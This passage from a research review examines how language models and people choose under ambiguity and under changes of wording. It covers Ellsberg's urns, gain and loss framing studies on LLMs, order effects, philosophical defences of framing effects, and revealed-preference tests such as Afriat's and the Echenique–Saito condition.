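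*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that attaches several small sets of extra weights to one language model and uses their disagreements to set a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer. The system commits to an answer only when no probabilities in its set would favour another. In Ellsberg's first choice, it would not commit to either bet, because red's probability of 1/3 lies inside yellow's range. As with Levi's account, the system would need a further rule, such as comparing worst cases, to favour red.

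That method adds ranges to a model, so it isn't evidence that ordinary chatbots already use them. The range GPT-4 mentioned when it explained its choice of red isn't much evidence either. Any model that can do the arithmetic could calculate that range from the number of balls in the puzzle and state it, whether or not the range affected its choice.

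## Whether choices survive a change of wording

No decision rule for unknown odds justifies changing a choice when only the wording changes. A model that does so either interpreted the two descriptions differently or has no policy over outcomes.

### Saved or lost

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios similar to the disease problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people, an organisation may lose a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always saves a third of what is at stake, and the risky option saves either all of it or nothing. Each scenario has a gain version ("200 units are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 units are lost for certain").

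Six models made 11,519 choices across all versions of the experiment, at a temperature of 1, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers randomised which option came first. When the models saw only the scenario, they took the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. Under loss wording, that share was between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick) lower. Four of the six gaps are larger than the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found in students.

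Some of this could be tie-breaking. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options save 200 on average and a model that maximises expected value would be indifferent between them. Breaking a tie by wording is a milder fault than reversing a strict preference, but it still means the wording determines the choice.

In the rest of the experiment, the model could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. This table gives the percentage points by which the safe option's share was lower under loss wording:

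| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Most of the gaps shrank, but this doesn't show that more information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details the cards added count against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the card on the worst case. They were already choosing the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so anything that pushed them towards safety would narrow the gap by raising safe choices under loss wording. The format also changed, because models with cards answered in two turns instead of one. GPT-4o-mini's result is more informative, since its gap grew back to 66 points even though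 the cards favoured the safe option.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in deaths. GPT-4.1 took the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both took it in at least 96% of runs in every other scenario. The outbreak described in deaths is the version closest to the textbook problem, so the models may have been repeating a familiar answer, or they may have been reacting to the mention of deaths. The researchers tested neither explanation.

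The size of the effect also depends on the exact sentences. When the researchers paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain-or-loss wording, the no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. Students who opened at most one card took the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. The students saw each topic in only one wording and saw the gain scenarios first, so topic and fatigue may account for some of that difference.

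### When the odds are a range

In two of the four scenarios, the fund and the wildfire, the gamble is ambiguous, with "an unknown chance—plausibly between 10% and 50%". In the outbreak and the storm, the chance is exactly one in three. This makes the experiment the closest published work to a joint test of framing and ambiguity.

The rules for unknown odds make clear predictions here. At a 10% chance, the gamble saves 60 of the 600 hectares on average, so a maxmin agent whose utility is proportional to the hectares saved takes the certain 200. An α-maxmin agent values the gamble at

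60α + 300(1 − α),

which is less than 200 when α is above 5/12. A Bayesian takes the certain 200 if its probability of success is below one third. Each of these agents may take either option, depending on α or on its probability, but none of them switches when "saved" becomes "lost".

The paper counts safe choices by scenario only for runs with cards. The first two columns below combine those runs. The last column gives a lower limit on the range gap for the runs without cards. For those runs, the overall gap is the average of the exact-chance gap and the range gap. The exact-chance gap can't exceed 100 points, so the range gap must be at least twice the overall gap, minus 100 points.

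| Model | Exact chance, with cards | Range, with cards | Range, no cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 3 | no limit |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 2 | no limit |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 61 | at least 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 0 | at least 23 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11 | 1 | at least 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48 | 22 | at least 58 |

With cards, the wording mattered less in the range scenarios for five of the six models. Ambiguity may have given them a reason to play safe that outweighed the wording, but other differences between the scenarios could also explain the result. The range scenarios make the gamble slightly worse, because at the midpoint of 30% it saves only 180 on average, and their worst-case card describes failure as "likely". The exact-chance group also contains the outbreak, which produced most of the gap in two of the models. Using the storm alone, the exact-chance gap falls to 1 point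 for GPT-4.1 and 3 for GPT-4o, about the same as their range gaps. The exact-chance gap is still larger than the range gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash (19 points against 3) and Llama 4 Maverick (47 against 22).

The no-card column is stronger evidence because it compares two wordings of the same range, so none of those complications applies. Four of the models must have changed their choices substantially when the odds were ambiguous and only the wording differed, which no single α or fixed probability can produce. These models could still follow a consistent rule within one kind of wording. Ellsberg's urns are always described in terms of winning, so a model could pass every urn test and still fail this one.

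GPT-4o-mini departed furthest from a worst-case rule. With cards, and with the fund described as a loss, it took the safe option in only 19 of 90 runs.

### Models that reason

None of these six models reasoned before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models, some that reason before answering and some that don't, with 360 Americans recruited online and an imaginary agent that always picks the higher expected payoff. They used three pairs of gambles, one of which was a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. They presented each pair as wins and as losses, in both orders, and with three different requests for an explanation, and they repeated every question ten times.

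The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like the imaginary agent, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. People had a correlation of 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles where people tend to depart from expected value.

Ge and colleagues defined order consistency as 1 minus the average change in the share choosing a gamble when the two options swapped places. Order barely affected reasoning models but strongly influenced conversational models. Conversational models also chose differently depending on whether the prompt asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence usually brought their choices closer to expected value, but asking for mathematics often moved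 them away again.

The measure of frame consistency is harder to interpret:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(A when the sums are wins) − P(B when they are losses)|.

An agent that maximises expected payoff scores 1, because it takes the bigger average win and avoids the bigger average loss. But losing $3,500 is a different outcome from winning it, so the score doesn't measure whether a choice stays the same when only the wording changes.

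The score can also be high for the wrong behaviour. Someone who takes a certain $3,500 win, then gambles to avoid a certain $3,500 loss, scores a perfect 1 on this pair, although this is the standard human asymmetry between gains and losses. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the certain sum both times scores 0, although this is consistent with expected utility theory. A group that splits evenly in both cases also scores 1. So the finding by Ge and colleagues, which somewhat surprised them, that people were much less sensitive to framing than conversational models doesn't mean that people would resist the wording in the disease problem. The result about order doesn't have this problem.

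Ge and colleagues point to training in mathematical reasoning as the difference between the two groups of models, based on pairs of related open models. They estimated how precisely each model follows its own values, using a parameter β like the one in the game study by Abels and colleagues, capped at 1,000. For losses, the chat version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had a β of 0.01, meaning it chose almost at random, while the mathematics version had a β of 403. For wins, the figures were 57 and 1,000.

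However, models trained this way also tend to write out their working before they answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the working. The Olmo 3 models give some reason to think the working is responsible. The 7-billion-parameter chat version began as an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already had some of the same training, yet it behaves like the other conversational models. Either its later training undid the effect, or the effect comes from doing the sum before answering.

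### Odds shown as past results

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. All the leading models then moved away from expected value. The shift was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open models shifted a lot, including those that reason. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value.

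The researchers call this the description-history gap. It resembles a framing effect, but a list of results doesn't give the same information as the odds that produced it. One of the pairs offers a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96. The first is slightly better on average, but in 20 draws from each, the second will have the better record nearly half the time. The list also reveals the true odds only partly, which turns a risky choice into an ambiguous one, and a sensible agent might well choose differently.

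The conversational models seem to have lost precision more than they gained caution. For wins, DeepSeek-Chat's β fell from 181 with stated odds to 11 with past results, and GPT-4.1's fell from 205 to 0.01. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact values, but a large fall means the model's choices followed the payoffs less closely. Both options in these questions usually had uncertain odds, so, unlike with Ellsberg's urns, there was often no bet with known odds to choose instead.

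### Advice on real decisions

Reasoning protected models less against changes in wording when they gave advice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will turn out well, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. They tested each scenario at four probabilities, and the model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

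Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets, or 32.4%. Only 42 of those changes were between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 cases the recommendation went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". So at least 92% of the changes made the advice less favourable when the prompt mentioned failure, and random variation wouldn't produce such a consistent shift in one direction.

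Zhang and colleagues also measured random variation directly. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and asked three models about each version three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings.

A model may have good reason to be unsure about the startup, because the prompt doesn't include how much the investment could return or how badly the user needs the money. Any of the three answers could be defensible, but a model with a consistent policy should choose the same one whether the odds are worded as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure.

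The share of sets in which a model changed its advice ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. It was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Ge and colleagues had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the reasoning models that framing hardly affects. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) also tested reasoning models and found that the language of a scenario explained much of the variation in how much risk the models took.

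One way to reconcile these results is that reasoning helps when the choice involves a calculation. Two of the three pairs that Ge and colleagues used have clearly different expected payoffs, and simple arithmetic settles the third. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which had models play a simple two-player game under 12 versions of the prompt, fits this explanation. When reasoning was on and the payoffs favoured one action, only 3 of 42 tests found a difference between versions, about as many as expected by chance. The startup question allows no such calculation because it gives no payoffs. Ellsberg's urns fall in between, because the arithmetic is easy but gives a tie if a model treats the unknown colours as equally likely.

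### Restating the probability

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the conversational prompts. The first, which they call probability canonicalization, replaces the sentence about the odds with one that gives the probability of a positive outcome as 60% and the probability of no positive outcome as 40%. The second leaves the sentence unchanged and adds an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording is positive or negative.

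Restating the odds cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. The instruction cut it only to 22.8%.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the gain and loss sentences both turn into the same standard sentence and the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is about the rate at which models give different answers to an identical prompt. Restating the question is a good fix for a company that builds an advice service, since its software can rewrite the user's question before the model sees it, but it doesn't make the model any less sensitive to wording. The restated sentence also puts the good outcome first, and if that tilts the advice, comparing two identical prompts can't reveal it.

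The instruction to work out both probabilities is the better test of the model itself. If a model had a policy over outcomes and was just careless about reading the odds, the instruction should have restored most of its lost consistency, but the three models recovered only about a third.

### What a steady choice can hide

A model can also give the same answer under both wordings and still be affected by them. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In a version of the classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording. Its choices showed almost no framing effect.

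But the probability Jev gave to the certain option fell from about 95% to about 61%. In a second scenario, which the researchers had adapted, Jev chose the certain option every time, and loss wording raised that option's probability by 11 points. A general tendency to gamble over losses would have lowered both probabilities, so Jev may be responding to the particular text of the well-known problem.

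Counting only the winning answer can therefore hide a framing effect, just as sampling at temperature zero hides how close a decision was.

### The order of the options

Swapping the order of two options is one of the smallest changes an experimenter can make, and it rarely gives the model new information. In one problem from Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and another that prevented more harm overall. It picked the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that programme was listed last, and 65.6% of the time when it was listed first.

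*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in models choosing between investment portfolios. The models' choices were largely coherent about the economic content, but they often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Further training could reduce these faults, so they don't seem to be fixed.

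Researchers usually ask in both orders and average the answers, but this makes a model that picks by position look indifferent, as happened with one version of Olmo 3 on the urns. Bini and colleagues always listed the known urn first, and the four models that chose it every time were conversational. Strong order effects in such models make it harder to rule out that the order influenced their choices.

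Translation also affects models' choices. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in Korean and in English, 40 times each. The share choosing a given option differed between the languages by about 20 percentage points on average. Translators can't always preserve the exact sense of a dilemma, so some of this gap may come from a real difference in meaning.

### One urn at a time

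Ambiguity aversion may depend on how an experimenter presents the bets. *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) proposed that people dislike unknown odds mainly when they compare them with something they know better. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes one of Fox and Tversky's studies in detail. In that study, 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket that could win $100. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 chips in an unknown mix.

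| Average price offered | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Students who saw both | $24.34 | $14.85 |

The students who saw both bags offered $9.49 more for the known one. Between the groups that saw a single bag, the difference disappeared.

This is hard to explain with any rule that values each bet by itself. A maxmin agent that considers every mix possible should offer almost nothing for the unknown ticket, whether or not it has seen the known bag. An SEU agent that thinks red and black are equally likely should offer the same for both tickets in either setting. A preference that appears only when the two bets are compared has to come from something else, such as feeling ignorant about one bag after seeing the other.

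Later studies disagree about whether the effect disappears completely. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people still avoided unknown odds when they judged each bet separately, though the difference in price was larger when they judged both together. Arlo-Costa and Helzner found no sign that the effect weakened. They asked 97 Carnegie Mellon students what they would offer for a $55 ticket. In one pair of groups, students who began with the known bag offered an average of $15.33, and those who began with the unknown bag offered $5.42. In the other pair, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. Arlo-Costa and Helzner assigned whole classes to each version, so differences between classes may have contributed.

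Fox and Tversky's answer to results like these was that someone who sees only the unknown bag may still think of a 50–50 bag, particularly if they have met the problem before. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any aversion to a single bag can be attributed to an imagined comparison. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) proposes a later version of the theory, in which people dislike betting in relative ignorance only to the extent that they think the answer is knowable. The contents of a sealed bag are knowable in this sense, unlike the next roll of a die.

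No published study appears to have run this test on a language model. Bini and colleagues and Tak and colleagues both described the two urns in the same prompt, so the nearly universal preference for the known urn could be a result of seeing them side by side. An experimenter could ask a model to price each ticket in a separate conversation, then to price both in one conversation. A maxmin agent would give the unknown ticket a lower price in both settings. A model that prefers stated odds only as a tie-breaker would price the tickets equally in both, and one that behaves like the Stanford students would give the unknown ticket a lower price only when it saw both urns. Separate conversations keep the two questions apart more cleanly than any laboratory can, but a model that has read about Ellsberg might still think of the missing urn and make the comparison.

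## When different wording is a good reason to choose differently

A listener can learn different things from two descriptions with the same literal content. An agent that chooses differently after hearing each one may be responding to what it learned, in which case both choices could come from a single policy.

### What a description gives away

Logical equivalence is too weak a test for calling a framing effect irrational, as Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker chose.

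A glass with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full. In one experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup and an empty one and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup. They then asked some participants to put "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table and others to put "a half-full cup" there. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely than the others to choose the one that had been full.

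Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager. People who had read that the team was impressive were more likely to mention its successes. So a manager who hears that 30 of the team's 50 projects succeeded, rather than that 20 failed, has some reason to think well of the team.

These inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people read that a basketball player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. People who read "made" tended to guess that a typical player makes fewer. The researchers passed these guesses on to other people, along with a neutral description that gave both percentages. Those people valued the player more highly if the guess they received came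 from someone who had read "made". In a further experiment, people who knew basketball well, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller framing effect.

This defence applies to some of the advice models give. A user who mentions a 40% chance that a friend's startup will fail may be worried, so a model could reasonably reply more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so there was no worried user, but the model had no information showing this.

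This defence fits the disease problem less well. Both programmes are described in terms of people saved, or both in terms of deaths, so the defence works only if the wording conveys information that favours one programme over the other. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the defence, say that nobody has shown this for risky choices.

### "At least 200"

Another defence of people's usual choices in the disease problem is that its two versions don't describe the same outcomes. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the certain programme saves between 200 and 600 people under the first wording. Under the second, at least 400 people die, so it saves between 0 and 200. The gamble saves either everyone or no one, so it still saves 200 people on average under both wordings. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible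 should therefore choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as people usually do.

The psychologist David Mandel tested this reading by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the certain programme when told that 200 people would be saved, and 26% chose it when told that 400 would die. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

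Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running the "exactly" version in class every year. Over two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

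In another experiment, Mandel asked participants how they had understood the number. The usual framing effect appeared among those who had read it as "at least" but not among those who had read it as exact. But they answered this question after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading isn't plausible for gambles over sums of money, where the effect also occurs. The "at least" reading probably explains some people's answers, but not the whole effect.

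The certain programme's description also leaves out what happens to the other people. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger spelled out that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared. This may be because the full description rules out other readings, or because it contains both wordings.

### Valuing one outcome in two ways

Perhaps an agent can be justified in switching even when the new wording gives it no extra information. McKenzie and colleagues point out that many preferences are incomplete. For example, someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If neither of two options is better for an agent, it can choose differently when the wording changes, and neither choice is a mistake. Like Levi's account of the urns, incomplete preferences would permit switching but don't explain why most switches go in the same direction.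 Two choices that are harmless separately can also make a bad combination, as in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles.

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, makes the bolder claim that a rational agent may knowingly value the same outcome differently under two descriptions. In one example, Agamemnon's fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical, because they form a circle only if the two descriptions count as one option. He argues that they can be rational because each description draws attention to real reasons that the other obscures, and someone facing a complicated decision should be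 sensitive to all of them.

In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, Fisher (2022) objects that Bermúdez's agents know that both descriptions pick out the same outcome, which undermines the attempt to restrict their preferences to outcomes under a description. Agamemnon must also either kill his daughter or not, and his two preferences don't determine which he should do. If he paid to switch from "murdering his daughter" to failing his people, and then paid again to switch to "following Artemis's will", he would end up with the outcome he started with.

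Even if Bermúdez is right, the argument doesn't apply to most framing experiments on models. Bermúdez's agent keeps both descriptions in mind, whereas a model that sees one wording per conversation has not weighed it against the other. Bermúdez also distinguishes this agent from people facing the disease problem, who typically back down once someone points out the inconsistency.

People backed down less in a study by McKenzie and colleagues. They showed people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other, and 71% chose the certain option under gain wording but 55% did under loss wording. About a fifth of participants changed their answer between versions. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those participants rated giving different answers 1.3 on average, and reading arguments for and against doing so barely changed their ratings.

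### A vote in which the wording changed nearly everything

One of the largest framing effects in language models comes from a game in which the players' choices affect each other. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, told models that everyone must choose between option A and option B. The rules, as their payoff table gives them, are:

| Your choice | Fewer than half choose B | At least half choose B |
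|---|---|---|
| A | You live | You live |
| B | You die | You live |

The personal wording begins with "If you choose option A, you will survive" and adds that you will die if you choose B and less than 50% of people do the same. In the group wording, those who chose B will die if more than 50% choose A, and "everyone will survive" if more than 50% choose B. In both versions, the model is told that the results will be announced and is asked what it would choose if it were a living person.

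The researchers gave each wording 20 times to 82 models from 11 families, each time in a new session at a temperature of 0.1. The models had to answer with a single letter. Each wording received 1,640 answers, and the models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the personal wording and 68.8% of answers to the group wording. These totals include refusals and other unusable replies, which made up 6% of answers to the personal wording and 10% of answers to the group wording.

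The effect of the wording differed widely between model families. Mistral's three models never chose B under the personal wording and always chose it under the group wording. The 14 Claude models' usable answers were all A under the personal wording (210 answers) and all B under the group wording (200 answers). DeepSeek's three models chose B 25% of the time under the personal wording and 35% under the group wording, a difference that could be due to chance.

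Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, but each leaves something out. The personal wording omits that people who choose B live if at least half of the others choose B too. The group wording omits that people who choose A live if A wins, and it doesn't cover an exact tie. Most readers would fill the first two gaps correctly, and a tie among billions of voters hardly matters. But readers of the personal wording have to work out that B can save everyone, which is explicit in the group wording.

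### What the other voters will do

An agent that cares only about its own survival should choose A under both wordings, because A is never worse for it and is better if too few people choose B. Expectations about what other people will choose can matter only to an agent that also cares whether those people live.

Suppose an agent values every life equally, including its own, and there are n voters. Its vote for B saves others only if it brings the total up to half, in which case it saves the roughly n/2 people who also chose B. If the agent considers every possible share of B voters equally likely, the chance of this is about 1/n. Choosing B therefore saves, on average,

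1/n × n/2 = 1/2 of a life,

and it costs the agent its own life with a probability of 1/2. The two options are tied. An essay from the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, favours the safe button partly because one person's press will almost certainly make no difference. But the number of lives at stake grows as fast as the chance of deciding the vote shrinks.

A change in expectations breaks the tie. If the agent thinks the share choosing B is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%, choosing B saves 1.25 lives on average and carries a 25% risk of dying. If it expects at most 20% to choose B, its vote can't save anyone and choosing B means certain death. So an agent could choose A under one wording and B under the other, without any change in its values, if it thought the wording would affect everyone else's choices. The suspicious Bayesian reasons similarly about the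 urn, treating the offer of a bet as evidence.

The expectation that most people will choose B is correct under the group wording. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) put nearly the same question to American adults, with a blue button for B and a red one for A. Blue got 64%, red got 19%, and 17% weren't sure. The result was similar when the colours were yellow and purple. An earlier Reddit poll recorded by Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia, also favoured B, by about 2,600 votes to 1,100. But YouGov didn't test the personal wording, so its survey can't show whether people would switch as the models did.

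The models may not have been reasoning about other voters. They weren't told that everyone else was reading the same words, though they might have assumed it. The group wording also resembles a puzzle that spread widely online in 2023, so a model may have been repeating the popular answer. When the models showed their reasoning, they chose B in 0.3% of answers to the personal wording and 25.4% of answers to the group wording, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% when they didn't. If the switch to B depended on thinking about other people's choices, visible reasoning should have preserved more of it. But this comparison is exploratory, and the answers with and without visible reasoning may come from different models.

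Wang and Zhang did not ask the models how many people they expected to choose B, so the result could reflect either a single policy that responds to those expectations or a habit of picking whichever option the prompt links to survival.

### When the defences fail

An experimenter can rule out each of these defences. If the agent knows that someone chose the wording by tossing a coin, it can't infer anything about the speaker from the wording. Showing both wordings together has much the same effect. Marking the quantities as exact removes the "at least" reading.

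Even if a coin toss decided the wording in the voting game, all the voters might still read the same words and react to them, so an agent could still have good reason to vote differently under different wordings. It would lose that reason only if it knew how the others would vote, or knew that their wording didn't depend on its own. Showing everyone both wordings would ensure the second condition.

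Wang and Zhang's game states its thresholds exactly, but the defence based on other voters still applies. The models also saw only one wording per session, with no hint that it was arbitrary. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios are less exact. "200 units are saved for certain" means that no fewer than 200 will be saved, but more could be, so the "at least" reading could explain part of the gap. That explanation is weaker for their reserve fund scenario, where the quantities are sums of money.

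The advice experiment came closer to meeting the conditions. Zhang and colleagues told a model to ignore whether the wording was positive or negative, so the user's apparent worry couldn't justify different advice, yet most of the inconsistency remained.

Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions give models the least reason to change their answers when the wording changes. Their two descriptions of the death toll in a conflict between India and Pakistan set the same explicit minimum, and neither suggests much about the speaker's opinion, yet the models' answers differed. The models were more consistent when the questions were asked in a single conversation, which is close to showing them both wordings together. But in all of these questions, the models were giving probabilities rather than making choices.

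## Tests that can separate the explanations

A worst-case rule, suspicion of the tester, and a habit of choosing bets with stated odds can all produce the same two answers to Ellsberg's questions, so a larger set of choices is more informative. For some kinds of choice, economists can use theorems to determine whether any consistent objective could explain the data, without first guessing what that objective is.

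### Looking for an objective

One test uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A ticket for either color pays $3 if a ball of that color is drawn. The experimenter sets the ticket prices, gives the agent money to spend on tickets, and repeats this at other prices.

Suppose red tickets cost $2, black tickets cost $1, and an agent with $12 buys 5 red and 2 black. Then the prices swap, and with another $12 it buys 2 red and 5 black. At the original prices, 2 red and 5 black would have cost $9, so the agent could have bought that mix and kept $3. After the swap, the same was true of 5 red and 2 black. No ranking of the two mixes fits both choices, so together they make no sense for any agent that wants more money, whatever it believes about the urn.

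The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function accounts for a finite set of such choices exactly when the set contains no circle of this kind, whatever its length (see Echenique, 2019, *New developments in revealed preference theory*). An agent that passes this test therefore can't fail a cleverer test of the same choices.

Afriat also proposed scoring agents that fail by the largest fraction of each budget at which the circles disappear. Here the rejected mix cost $9 out of $12, so the score is 0.75, and the agent may be wasting up to a quarter of its money.

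### What expected utility adds

Now suppose the agent has $30 after the prices swap and buys 6 red and 12 black. The choices no longer form a circle, because that mix would have cost $24 at the original prices and the agent had only $12. Some utility function fits both choices, but SEU does not.

When red cost twice as much as black, the agent held 5 red and 2 black, even though swapping the amounts would have saved $3. When black cost twice as much as red, it held more black, even though swapping would have saved $6. No fixed probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that the agent considers red more likely and the second implies that it considers black more likely.

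Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the complete condition for an SEU agent with concave utility, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the one before. Such an agent divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each colour does equal good:

P(red) × u′(red payout) / price of red = P(black) × u′(black payout) / price of black.

Here u′ is the value of one more dollar at a given payout. An agent that holds more red tickets gets a larger payout from red, where an extra dollar is worth no more than it would be under black. To justify twice the price, red must then be at least twice as likely as black. The other choice requires black to be at least twice as likely as red. Whenever an agent holds more red in choice 1 and more black in choice 2, the prices have to satisfy

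(price of red / price of black in choice 1) × (price of black / price of red in choice 2) ≤ 1.

In the example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

Concavity allows the condition to detect subtler conflicts. Suppose that in choice 2 red costs $4 and black costs $3, and the agent still holds more black. Swapping the amounts would have cost more, so this choice needn't mean that the agent considers black more likely. But concavity implies that it must consider black at least three-quarters as likely as red, while choice 1 requires red to be at least twice as likely as black. The agent fails because the product of these bounds, 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, exceeds 1.

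For larger datasets, Echenique and Saito use chains of pairs, each comparing a larger payout with a smaller one. Every state of the world and every budget must appear as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller ones, so the unknown probabilities cancel and only prices remain. If no chain has a product of price ratios above 1, which a computer can check quickly, then some set of probabilities and some concave utility fit the data exactly.

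With only two colours, though, the test is poor at detecting ambiguity aversion. A maxmin agent judges a mix with more red by its lowest probability of red. It would buy more red at twice the price only if that lowest probability were at least 2/3, and more black at twice the price only if its highest probability of red were at most 1/3. Both can't be true, so a maxmin agent with concave utility can't make the offending choices either. It typically buys equal amounts, which removes its exposure to the ratio of the balls, but an SEU agent that strongly dislikes risk does that too. Echenique and Saito show that SEU and maxmin are indistinguishable in some situations.

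### Andrews's proposal

Andrews argues that researchers should use such theorems to evaluate language models and perhaps to train them. De Finetti's theorem applies to stated probabilities, Afriat's to preferences, and the Echenique–Saito condition to both jointly. A program writes the choice problems, records the model's answers and calculates how far they are from satisfying the relevant condition. Researchers don't need to know the right answers, and they can give a model far more problems than a person would sit through.

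The SEU score that Andrews proposes disregards small differences between payouts. One payout counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e. The score is the value of e at which the violation disappears as e is lowered from 1. In the example with $12 and $30, the agent held 5 red against 2 black, and then 12 black against 6 red. The violation disappears at e = 6/12, so the score is 0.5. If the agent had held 10.1 black and 9.8 red after the prices swapped, the score would be 0.97, because treating those amounts as equal would remove the violation.

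Andrews recommends assigning the model one role for each batch of questions, since a model may reasonably express different beliefs in different roles. The batch should also include several descriptions of the same problem, so that a framing effect counts as a violation. This is sensible for grading a model, but a low score on the combined data could come from ambiguity aversion, the wording, or both. A researcher would also have to score each wording separately to tell which.

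A model could score high on the SEU test even with absurd beliefs or harmful goals. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model chooses badly, because SEU excludes ambiguity aversion, and Andrews allows that some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to have it. A model that fails the SEU test could still pass a similar test for maxmin or a related rule.

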